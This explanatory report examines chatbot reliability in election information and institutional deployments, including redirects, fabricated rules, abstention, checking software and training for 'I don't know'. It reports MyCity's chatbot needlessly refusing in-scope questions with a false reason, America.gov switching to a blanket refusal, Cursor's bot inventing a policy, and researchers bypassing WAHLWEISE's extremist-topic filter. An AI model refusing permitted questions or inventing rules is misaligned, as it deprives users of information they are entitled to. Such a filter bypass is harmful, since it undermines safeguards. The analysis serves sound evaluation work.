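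The argument resumed in November 2026, after Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) announced, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes NPR's reporting, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude gave wrong answers about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

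Anthropic objected that part of the research used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. If so, the consumer version's prompt did little to improve accuracy. It could still have made Claude send users to official sources much more often, which a comparison of answers might miss, especially if the redirects appeared outside the answers.

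### Redirects that don't depend on the model

For the 2026 midterms, the companies' main measures rely more on software around the model than on instructions telling it to refer people to official sources. The three largest American developers all use voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that collects it with state and local officials.

- OpenAI's integration brings registration rules, deadlines and voting locations directly into ChatGPT. It was live across the US by 20 October 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), and replies include links to official election sources.
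- Anthropic displays a banner on Claude's website when someone asks about registration, polling places, dates or ballots. As Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains, it leads to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works.
- Google planned to show official data in its AI search features and the Gemini app, as Richardson (2026) set out in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) adds that Gemini would get it after Search.

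A banner appears even if the model doesn't mention an official site or has been told to keep its replies short, which is why States United recommends banners. But banners don't carry over to other companies' products that use the model. In 2024, Anthropic said its pop-up wouldn't appear through the API, so a library that built its chatbot on Claude couldn't count on having one. Tests that cover only the model's text miss banners, so they may understate how often users of Claude's own website see a referral.

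OpenAI's change also makes it possible to test States United's explanation. If ChatGPT used to refer voters to a lookup tool because it couldn't find their polling place, it has less reason to do so now that it can. The links to official sources would then have to come from the integration. States United and ISD both collected their data before October, so neither dataset can be used for this test.

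Anthropic also tested whether questions about the midterms led Claude to search the web. Across more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Starting a search doesn't ensure that the model finds the current rule or passes it on, so the company overstates the result when it concludes that users "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". In ISD's June test, with web search enabled, Sonnet 4.6 gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of the ordinary English questions.

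Other companies had published less. In June, Bernard found nothing about safeguards for Meta AI in Meta's election statement, no update from Microsoft since the previous election cycle, and no clear election policy at xAI, which makes Grok. NPR reported that by November, Microsoft and SpaceX, which by then owned Grok, had still not published midterm policies. Even so, Grok was one of the two models that redirected users most often in response to ISD's loaded questions.

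### Links that lead nowhere

States United checked whether a chatbot mentioned or linked to a state site. This doesn't tell us whether the voter found the right page there, and a user could get such a referral and still not find what they needed.

Chatbots sometimes invent addresses for official sources. In the 2024 retest, Claude correctly answered that Nevada voters could register on election day, but linked to a voter website that doesn't exist. In the earlier API test, Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, gave the wrong email address for the Los Angeles registrar. These are fabrications like the $5 card fee, but they may be more persuasive than most because a web address looks like something the user could check.

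Chatbots also link to official pages that no longer exist. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, discussed the center's August 2026 study of chatbot responses. One in three responses contained broken links or misleading citations, one in three contained a factual error, and half had at least one of these problems. Many of the broken links led to pages from the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency that the Trump administration had taken down.

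The Brennan Center was testing how chatbots respond to election conspiracy theories, so its one-in-three figure may not apply to someone asking how to register to vote. The figure also combines broken links with misleading citations, which are harder to detect because a working page can reassure users who don't read closely enough to see that it doesn't support the answer.

A deployer can prevent most invented addresses by putting the correct ones in the prompt, as in the library's draft, or by having software add them after the model writes its reply. Software can also open every link once a day and report the dead ones. A person or another model has to check whether a page supports the answer.

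Official pages can also be out of date. ISD's researchers advise election offices to look for stale pages, old PDFs and leftover material from past elections. Norden raised the harder question of what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted agency starts publishing false information, but he didn't have an answer. States United makes a reasonable case for state election sites in particular, because the office that sets a deadline is normally the first to publish a change to it. That is a reason to prefer those sites to Wikipedia, but it doesn't make every government page reliable.

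### Whether anyone follows the link

There is almost no evidence on how people respond to these redirects. States United and ISD collected chatbots' replies but didn't track what voters did after reading them. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), when France called a snap election that Claude's training data didn't cover, the company stated Claude's knowledge cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and the election banner. Anthropic says this helped users understand the model's limits and encouraged them to seek authoritative sources, but it gives no figures.

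Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could presumably count the clicks on their own banners and links. Clicks alone would be hard to interpret, because someone might ignore the link and phone the county office, or click and give up on a confusing page. A more useful test would be to show people the same answer with or without a redirect and compare how many end up with the right deadline. Some of the answers should be wrong, since the redirect is meant to help people correct those.

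The wording of a redirect probably affects whether people follow it. Voters who ask for their polling place and get only an address lookup tool have to use the tool to find the answer, but those who get five clear steps for registering, followed by a link, may feel they have all they need. If so, people are least likely to follow a redirect when it comes with a confident but wrong answer. This is a guess, but it affects the choice of when to redirect.

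### Always, or only when unsure

States United recommends a direct link to the state's election website in every answer about voting, mainly arguing that the link works whether or not the model has its facts right. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly says that in high-stakes situations such as elections, chatbots should connect people directly to the most important sources.

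A chatbot can instead send users to an official source only when it has no answer or has low confidence in one. This keeps ordinary replies short and lets users treat the link as a sign of a problem. If a link appears under every answer, users soon see it as a standard disclaimer.

Whether users discover more mistakes when a chatbot always redirects them, or only when it is uncertain, depends on how often they follow each kind of redirect and how many of its wrong answers the chatbot flags as uncertain. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about voting and gets 120 wrong, the 12% that ISD found in English. The other numbers here are invented. If the chatbot flags a quarter of its wrong answers as uncertain and redirects users only in those cases, and 60% of them follow the redirect, 18 people discover the mistake. If it always redirects but only 20% follow, 24 people do.

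In general, always redirecting catches more mistakes if

*a* > *d* × *s*,

where *a* is the share of users who follow a constant redirect, *s* is the share who follow a selective one, and *d* is the share of wrong answers that the model doubts. In the example, 0.20 is more than 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.15. If the model doubted half of its wrong answers, the right-hand side would be 0.30 and the selective policy would win. Nobody has measured *a* or *s*. For voting questions, *d* is probably low, given how many models in ISD's study confidently repeated the old Pennsylvania and Arizona rules.

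A deployer can also combine the two, putting a standing link under every answer on the subject and adding a plain warning when the chatbot couldn't find something. With the first set of numbers, 18 people would catch the mistake through the warnings on the 30 doubtful answers, and another 18 through the standing link on the other 90. That doubles the selective policy's result, as long as seeing the link all the time doesn't make people ignore the warnings too.

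This only holds if the redirect comes with an answer. In 2024, Gemini's consumer chatbot told people to search Google instead of answering, and Proof News described Gemini's and Meta AI's stock replies as accurate but not very informative. Doing the same in ISD's English test would have prevented the 12% of answers that were outdated or inaccurate, but also the 71% that were accurate and complete. For polling places, replacing the answer with a redirect made sense as long as chatbots couldn't look up an address, and the experts who tested GPT-4 praised it for redirecting people.

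A constant redirect is also simpler to trigger, because the model, or software around it, only has to recognise that a question is about voting, without judging whether its answer is right. X took this approach with Grok in August 2024, after five secretaries of state complained that the chatbot had given false ballot deadlines. ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot* (2024) reports that Grok began placing a notice before its answers to election questions, pointing users to an official site.

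The case for always sending people to an official source is strongest where the rules change, mistakes have serious consequences and one office is responsible for the answer. Most of the library's questions aren't like that, and a visitor who asks about Sunday opening hours doesn't need to be referred to the front desk. Charges are more like voting rules, because they change and visitors act on them. The library's software could add a link to the fees page to every answer about money, and the chatbot could mention the front desk when it can't find the amount.

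## What happened in government and company chatbots

A chatbot built for one organisation has a narrower job than the general-purpose chatbots in the election studies, and it usually answers from a fixed set of pages, as the library's would. But its mistakes can do more harm, because people assume that an organisation knows its own rules. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that when the UK government tested this assistant, some users believed its answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK.

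Few of these organisations publish their full system prompts. If one of their chatbots invents a rule, outsiders can tell that its safeguards failed, but not whether the model disobeyed an instruction to admit ignorance, because the prompt may not have included one.

### Invented rules at Air Canada and Cursor

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't cover trips that had already happened.

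British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, so the link didn't excuse the airline. The ruling matters for deployers who rely on a redirect to make up for wrong answers, although a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

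The Air Canada case is weak evidence about language models, though people often cite it as an example of AI hallucination. The airline didn't explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee could have written the wrong answer into a script.

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, were logged out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to the company and got a reply from "Sam", an AI support bot, which said that a subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed. The user posted the reply on Reddit, and other customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised and traced the logouts to a change in how Cursor secured users' sessions. The company also promised to label support emails written by AI.

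Cursor's bot probably had no document about the new fault that was logging users out, and it invented a policy that would explain the logouts. The invention was unusually convincing because it matched what users saw on their own computers. A better reply would have said that the bot couldn't find a reason for the logouts and had passed the question to a person.

Each of these cases involves a single reply, and neither company has published how many other questions its chatbot answered correctly. The cases show that an invented rule can be costly, but not how often chatbots invent them.

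### New York's MyCity chatbot

In March 2024, Kevin Kim, then New York City's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case in a panel discussion. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Kim's department had helped launch a chatbot for business owners the previous autumn, as part of the MyCity website. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the NYC Mayor's Office promised that the chatbot would give them trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages.

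At the end of that month, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, published their own tests of the chatbot. It told them that employers could take workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, except that landlords can refuse vouchers in rare circumstances.

The city responded by making the warnings on the chatbot's page more prominent. The warnings now described the chatbot as a beta product and advised visitors not to use its replies as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city hasn't published the system prompt, but officials apparently didn't add the warnings to it. Any deployer could easily make this mistake, since a warning on a web page doesn't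 affect the model unless it is also in the prompt.

At a council hearing that September, Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, described a more substantial fix (transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). The city had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 over the summer. It had also added controls for questions beyond the chatbot's capability. The chatbot now told users that such questions were outside its use case and referred them to the disclaimer. This does little to redirect users, because the disclaimer doesn't contain the answer.

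The next detailed evidence, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), shows that by then the chatbot was also making the opposite mistake, claiming ignorance about topics it was supposed to cover. When asked about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, which are all New York City government topics, it replied that it had no information and added, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics."

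The city's own staff had analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. That would be a false abstention rate of up to 48%, but the audit doesn't explain how staff chose the questions. If they picked ones that had caused trouble, the rate for ordinary questions would be lower.

Small changes in wording could decide whether a user got an answer. The chatbot gave no useful reply to a question about summer programmes for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors changed this to "5 year old kid". "NYC" and "nyc" also led to different results. When the auditors asked twice whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer.

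The information was therefore probably in the city's pages. The search may have missed the right passage, or a filter may have wrongly classified the question as outside the chatbot's scope. Either way, the stock reply gave users a false reason for the lack of an answer, and someone who believed it might conclude that the city had no rule about restaurant trash. The auditors add that the sensitivity to wording could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

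City officials disputed the criticism, saying the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations and negative feedback on about 2.25% of replies. The auditors recalculated accuracy using the number of questions people had asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also noted that 50 of the 70 users who rated a reply in July and August (71%) rated it negatively.

The two feedback figures seem to describe the same clicks. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in those two months, and 50 negative ratings come to about 2.3% of that. Neither figure is a good measure of how often the chatbot failed. The city counted everyone who didn't click as satisfied, while the auditors counted only the 3% or so who did, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to click.

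A claim of almost no hallucinations also means little on its own. The city defined a hallucination as a false or made-up reply, including any answer based on material from outside its approved sites. The definition doesn't cover a needless "I don't have information on that."

The new controls and the later stock reply suggest that the city may have stopped fabrication by making its chatbot abstain too much. This is unconfirmed because nobody asked the chatbot the same questions before and after the changes. The journalists in 2024 were also looking for dangerous answers, whereas the auditors mostly reported missing and inconsistent ones.

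Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, as reported in The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February and now directs visitors to its main website.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government tested its chatbot for longer before releasing it, and published more figures. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. It became available in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

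The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the system prompt without quoting it. The prompt tells the Anthropic model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. If the guidance doesn't fully answer a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant page. A separate step first sorts incoming messages by type, so that a request for advice gets a different kind of reply from a question about a rule. The agency says that a partial answer that admits its limits, or no answer, is better than a misleading one.

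The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) summarises the main figures from two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Its answer rate, the share of in-scope questions that get an answer, reached 88%.

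If both of the latest figures apply to the same kinds of question, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. This comes closer than anything published about MyCity to the two measures a deployer needs, but neither error figure is quite the right one:

- The 9 flawed answers aren't all fabrications. Assessors accept an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published government content, and the ones that fail often cover part of a question but not all of it.
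- The 12 unanswered questions aren't all false abstentions. A question can be in scope even though the guidance doesn't settle it, and then abstaining is correct.

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports a few hallucinations in an earlier trial, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions, but gives no count. In the later web pilot, some people who worded their questions unclearly got no answer, because the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence.

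To fix this, the agency let the chatbot ask users what they meant. This could reduce both kinds of error, because the model can ask a question instead of guessing or declining to answer. A clarifying question would have been a better response to "kid 5 year old" than New York's stock reply. The agency doesn't give the answer rate from before this change, and it changed other parts of the system between the pilots, so outsiders can't tell how much the clarifying questions helped.

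Much of this progress doesn't show up in user surveys. In the first experiment, nearly 70% of users found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the later app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%, but these apparently come from just 45 responses, so the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to fabrication, since a user who gets a confident, invented rule may be happy with it until they act on it.

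The agency also reports that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate or harmful replies. That is a good result on refusal, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot admits that the guidance lacks an answer.

GOV.UK Chat has an advantage that a prompt can't supply, because the agency filters GOV.UK's pages before the search, giving priority to authoritative and up-to-date ones. It then re-ranks the results to move more current and relevant material up. A library could do the same on a small scale by deleting its old price lists.

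### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system went further and rewrote its source material. Its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), helps people without a lawyer go through probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's estate. The courts built it with LawDroid, a legal technology company.

The Alaska Court System's user guide, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, describes a chatbot that draws only on the courts' web pages. AVA can't give legal advice, predict the outcome of a case or answer questions about other kinds of case or other states' laws. Each answer links to its source pages, which the courts ask users to check. The guide doesn't include the system prompt. Most of these limits depend on a question's subject, which a model can recognise fairly easily.

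Staff tested AVA with 91 questions that people might ask about probate. They recorded each answer and assessed whether it was correct and clear. In some answers, AVA inferred legal principles that were wrong, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. An instruction to use only the supplied pages may not prevent this kind of error, because a model that uses only correct pages can still combine two rules into a third that doesn't exist.

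The builders responded mainly by giving the model less to infer. They turned frequently asked questions from official material into question-and-answer pairs and had each pair legally vetted before adding it. When a user's question matches a pair, AVA can restate an answer that a person has already approved. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reports that the builders also worked to keep outside sources from leaking into replies. They found that telling the model to cite its source helped them confirm whether an answer was right.

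Vetted answers take a lot of work, because the court's staff have to write them and someone has to revise them whenever the law changes. The answers also can't cover every situation, so AVA still needs to detect when a question doesn't match any of them.

AVA asks for details when a question is vague. In an example from the Cyberjustice Laboratory's write-up of an earlier webinar, also called *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, someone asks, "Do I need to go to court?" and AVA asks about the type of probate, the value of the estate and the documents involved.

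The builders report that vetting greatly reduced hallucinations, but the published accounts don't give the number of wrong answers among the 91, before or after. For Beagle+, a similar chatbot from the People's Law School in British Columbia, the makers report accuracy of 70% with GPT-3.5, 90% with GPT-4, and 99% once they had also improved the search, filtered replies and added review by legal experts. In one early error, the chatbot endorsed the common but false belief that private car sales are always final. These are the makers' own figures and they don't define a correct answer, so the sequence of improvements is the most useful part. The better model removed about two-thirds of the errors, and the other changes removed most of the rest.

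AVA went public in January 2026 after repeated delays. By then, the team had cut its 91 test questions to 15 for continuing checks, according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). Fifteen questions can catch a serious breakdown after an update, but they are too few to measure a low error rate. A chatbot that gets 5% of questions wrong has about a 46% chance (0.95^15) of answering 15 randomly chosen questions correctly, and about a 1% chance of answering 91 correctly. AVA's builders presumably kept the most important questions, which makes the short list more useful than a random one. But a chatbot will also tend to do better on the questions its developers used to refine it than on new ones.

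### Two chatbots for Germany's 2025 election

Two chatbots offered to explain party positions before Germany's federal election in February 2025. Wahl.Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and WAHLWEISE on Meta's Llama, and both retrieved passages from the parties' election programmes.

Wahl.Chat's published guidelines required its answers to be based on the supplied programme excerpts, present positions neutrally and link to the sources. The portion quoted in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) doesn't cover what to do when a programme doesn't address the question.

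Dormuth and colleagues compared both chatbots with the Wahl-O-Mat, an official website on which parties state whether they agree with, disagree with or are neutral on a list of political statements. They asked each chatbot 380 questions, covering five parties' positions on all 38 statements in two wordings. One wording offered "neutral" as an option, while the other asked only whether the party agreed or not.

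Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's official position in 25% of cases. In most of these, one was neutral and the other took a definite position, but in 5.5%, or 21 answers, Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the party's view. For example, the liberal FDP agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat said the party might oppose this because it favoured climate-friendly technology.

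An instruction to use only the excerpts wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the inference started from something in them. Google's advice to allow deductions from supplied text makes sense for adding up overdue fines, but it is riskier for political positions, because a party that likes one technology might not ban another.

Wahl.Chat could also abstain on such questions, but not reliably. When asked about the Greens' view on removing extra EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, it first suggested that the party would probably oppose this. When asked the same question two days later, it replied that the material contained no explicit position and allowed no clear conclusion.

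WAHLWEISE scored much worse, differing from the official positions in 54% of cases. But Dormuth and colleagues counted a reply as "neutral" if it found no clear position, lacked context or refused to answer. When WAHLWEISE admitted that it couldn't find a party's view, they therefore marked the reply wrong if the party supported the statement and right if the party was officially neutral. Because the 54% includes abstentions as well as invented positions, it doesn't measure how often WAHLWEISE fabricated an answer.

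Another problem with the comparison is that parties answered the Wahl-O-Mat's statements directly, so a party may have taken a position there on something its programme never mentions. A chatbot that reads only the programmes should then abstain, but the study would count the abstention as a deviation for either chatbot.

The clearest failures in WAHLWEISE came from the second wording, which asked only whether a party agreed. In 84 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, the chatbot gave a neutral reply under the first wording and a negative one under the second. For instance, the Social Democrats' programme explicitly supported military aid to Ukraine. Under the first wording, WAHLWEISE found no clear position, presumably because it had missed the passage. Under the second, it replied that the party did not agree, citing the lack of a clear position.

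This is a premise denial, as when the model gave copper horse armor 0 points because its passages didn't mention the item. A library visitor who asks "Do you charge for a replacement card, yes or no?" could get a "no" for the same reason. An abstention instruction could address this by telling the model it may decline to choose even if the user offers only two options.

WAHLWEISE also had a filter for extremist topics, but the filter could be bypassed, and the chatbot had no good abstention rule behind it. When the researchers asked for the parties' views on 54 sensitive terms, the filter blocked 43. They got past it every time by first asking a harmless question about education and then asking which party was most likely to share the group's values. For a banned far-right group, WAHLWEISE named the FDP, citing the "liberal and cosmopolitan" attitude of both. The researchers' question assumed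 that some party must fit, and the model answered as if one did.

All these tests took place within about two weeks, and the researchers couldn't reproduce some of the results a few days later, particularly for Wahl.Chat. The percentages describe two services in February 2025 and may not hold for later versions.

### America.gov stops answering

America.gov is a US government chatbot for finding federal information and services. On 29 September 2026, the day it launched, users asked it whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. It replied that official federal assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. This contradicts President Trump's claim to have won. The next day, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot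 pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

The second reply is a refusal, not an abstention. The chatbot had answered from official assessments the day before, and there is no sign, in the reply or elsewhere, that those assessments had become unavailable. If a rule makes a chatbot decline every question about past elections, it will decline whether or not it has the relevant records, so its reply doesn't show whether it has them.

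It isn't clear why the reply changed or whether anyone deliberately restricted the chatbot. The White House didn't immediately comment on whether its settings had been altered, but said in a statement to US media that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide the most accurate and reliable federal information.

The change could have come from a new line in the system prompt or a filter outside the model. It could also have been chance, since MyCity's chatbot gave different replies to identical questions. But the new reply describes a general policy, which makes a restriction more likely.

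On 30 September, the chatbot still used official price data to reject Trump's claim that the US had its worst inflation ever under Joe Biden. Any restriction was therefore narrower than a ban on contradicting the president. A rule against discussing past elections would fit both replies.

A government may have reasons to keep its chatbot out of political arguments, and saying plainly that it won't discuss a subject is more honest than falsely saying "I don't have that information." But whether federal assessments found widespread fraud is a matter of public record, and the refusal could leave users thinking the government has no answer. America.gov could decline to comment and still link to the assessments.

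Anyone who tests a government chatbot for abstention should therefore record both whether it answered and the reason it gave. They could also ask a less political question about the same subject, such as the title of the federal assessment. If the chatbot can name the document but won't report its findings, the cause is a rule about the subject rather than a lack of information.

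## Checks and training that back up the prompt

Alaska's courts and the UK government made their chatbots more reliable partly by improving the web pages their answers draw on. If a chatbot still invents fees, its deployer can add software that checks each reply before the visitor sees it. Whoever controls the model can also train it to abstain. Either way, the deployer needs a test that can show whether the change worked.

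### A gate that blocks unsupported replies

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an abstention instruction with a gate, which is software that replaces weakly supported replies with an abstention. The gate gives each reply three scores between 0 and 1:

- Agreement (*A*) is the share of three separately generated replies that give the most common answer.
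- Stability (*P*) measures how closely the reply matches the one the model gives when the software rephrases the question.
- Coverage (*C*) is the share of the reply's content words that appear in the supplied text. If there is no text, it is 0.

The support deficit is

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3,

and the gate blocks the reply if *S* is above 0.55. A reply therefore gets through only if the three scores add up to at least 1.35.

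An invented library fee could pass easily. Suppose the search returns a page about lost books, and the chatbot answers "A replacement card costs $5" in two of its three attempts, so *A* is 0.67. The page contains "replacement", "card" and "costs" but not "$5", so *C* is 0.75. Even if *P* is only 0.5, the total is 1.92. Hintsanen acknowledges that word overlap is only a rough substitute for checking whether the text supports the reply.

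The main test had 50 questions. Ten were answerable, ten had no answer in the text, ten had two contradictory sources, ten had related but insufficient text, and ten were unanswerable but came with a demand for a confident answer. The table shows how often each model fabricated.

| | No instruction | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
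| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate did worst on contradictory sources, where it let through 70% of the answers from both GPT-4o models. The models picked one source's answer and repeated it consistently in words from the text, so all three scores were high enough to pass. The instruction prevented these errors, but it also made each GPT-4o model abstain on one of the ten answerable questions, none of which the gate alone blocked.

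Hintsanen concludes that deployers should combine the instruction with the gate, but the evidence for this is thin. Adding the gate didn't improve either GPT-4o model, and it removed only one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three fabrications.

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set based on common misconceptions, without any accompanying text. With the instruction, both GPT-4o models abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62. The gate alone blocked at least 98 answers from each model.

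This result supports the gate less strongly than it appears to, because the test counted every answer as a fabrication, even a true one. Without text, *C* is 0, so *A* and *P* must add up to at least 1.35. If the three replies all differ, *A* is 0.33 and even a perfect *P* isn't enough. The gate was mostly enforcing a rule against answering without documents, which software can do with far less computation by checking whether the search returned anything.

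The model also has to generate at least four replies for each one the gate shows, which adds cost and may add delay. All three models are old, and the gate helped the oldest most. It might help less with a current model that follows instructions closely, but Hintsanen's data aren't enough to tell.

The library could try a narrower check that compares every dollar amount in a reply with the amounts in the supplied pages. This would catch the invented $5 unless a page lists $5 for something else. It would also block the correct total of 75 cents a day for three overdue books, so the software would need to allow totals when the chatbot shows the arithmetic. Setiawan's checks against the model's memory wouldn't help, because the model never learned the fee.

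### Replies that carry a label

Software can check a reply more easily if the chatbot has to declare what the reply is based on. Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Engineering a Schizophrenia Chatbot*, describe a GPT-4 chatbot that explains a patients' manual about schizophrenia. It starts each reply with a label, which is either the name of a section in the manual or a code. One code, "sources_dont_contain_answer", means that the chatbot couldn't find the answer in the manual. The reply then goes through these steps:

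1. If the label is missing or malformed, or names a section that doesn't exist, the software deletes the reply and has the chatbot write another.
2. The label determines which AI judges read the reply. If it names a section, a judge compares the reply with that section. Otherwise, judges check that any unsupported claim is uncontroversial and comes with a disclaimer, and that the chatbot isn't acting as a therapist.
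3. The first judges run on GPT-3.5, which is fast. If one of them objects, judges running on GPT-4 make the final decision.
4. If a GPT-4 judge rejects the reply, another model rewrites it.

The GPT-4 judges sometimes took over 30 seconds, which is a long wait for someone using a chatbot.

The published version, *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* (2025), tests the judges and rewriting on difficult conversations. The researchers first talked to the chatbot until it began to stray from the manual. AI "users" then tried to draw it further into giving advice on subjects such as diet. Three people scored the replies out of 4 for staying within the manual or being open about going beyond it. With the judges and rewriting on, 29 of 36 replies scored at least 3, compared with 3 of 36 with them off.

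The large difference comes from the judges and rewriting, not from the label alone. The person who wrote the judges' prompts also designed the test. On ten more ordinary questions, the filter flagged two replies, and most raters agreed with the criticism both times.

The library could use the label without the AI judges. Its chatbot would start each reply with the name of a page or with NOT_FOUND, and the software would hide this label from the visitor. If the label is NOT_FOUND, the software could add the front desk's number, so the redirect wouldn't depend on the model. Staff could also count the NOT_FOUND labels to track how often the chatbot says it couldn't find something.

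But the model chooses the label, so it may invent the $5 fee and still label the reply "borrowing rules". The label shows staff which page to open, and software can confirm that the chatbot received that page. A person or another model still has to check whether the page lists the fee.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Unlike checks, which leave the model unchanged, training can alter how readily it abstains, and perhaps how well it distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. In reinforcement learning, a model replies to many questions, software scores the replies, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

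Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a reward *r* for "I don't know". They trained two small models on medical entrance exam questions with four possible answers plus "I don't know". The prompt told the models to answer only if certain. With a probability *p* of being right, answering scores better than abstaining if

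*p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, or *p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

This formula gives the break-even column in the table. The other columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
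| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, even a random guess among four answers scored as well on average, and neither model ever abstained. Higher rewards for abstaining led to fewer errors but also fewer correct answers.

The loss of right answers is clearer in a comparison with the untrained models, which had the same "I don't know" option. Untrained Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 removed 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 17 right ones. With a reward of 0, Qwen lost about ten right answers and gave as many wrong ones as before training. The test had only around 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

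Granite also abstained more than its reward justified. When the reward for abstaining was 0, it was right on about 71% of the questions it still answered. When the reward was 0.3, answering was justified if it was right at least 65% of the time, but Granite stopped answering altogether.

Granite had the opposite difficulty on open-ended maths problems. It almost never abstained before training, so the software had almost no abstentions to reward, and it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and replaced a random 30% of those answers with "I don't know". After both stages, Granite's wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

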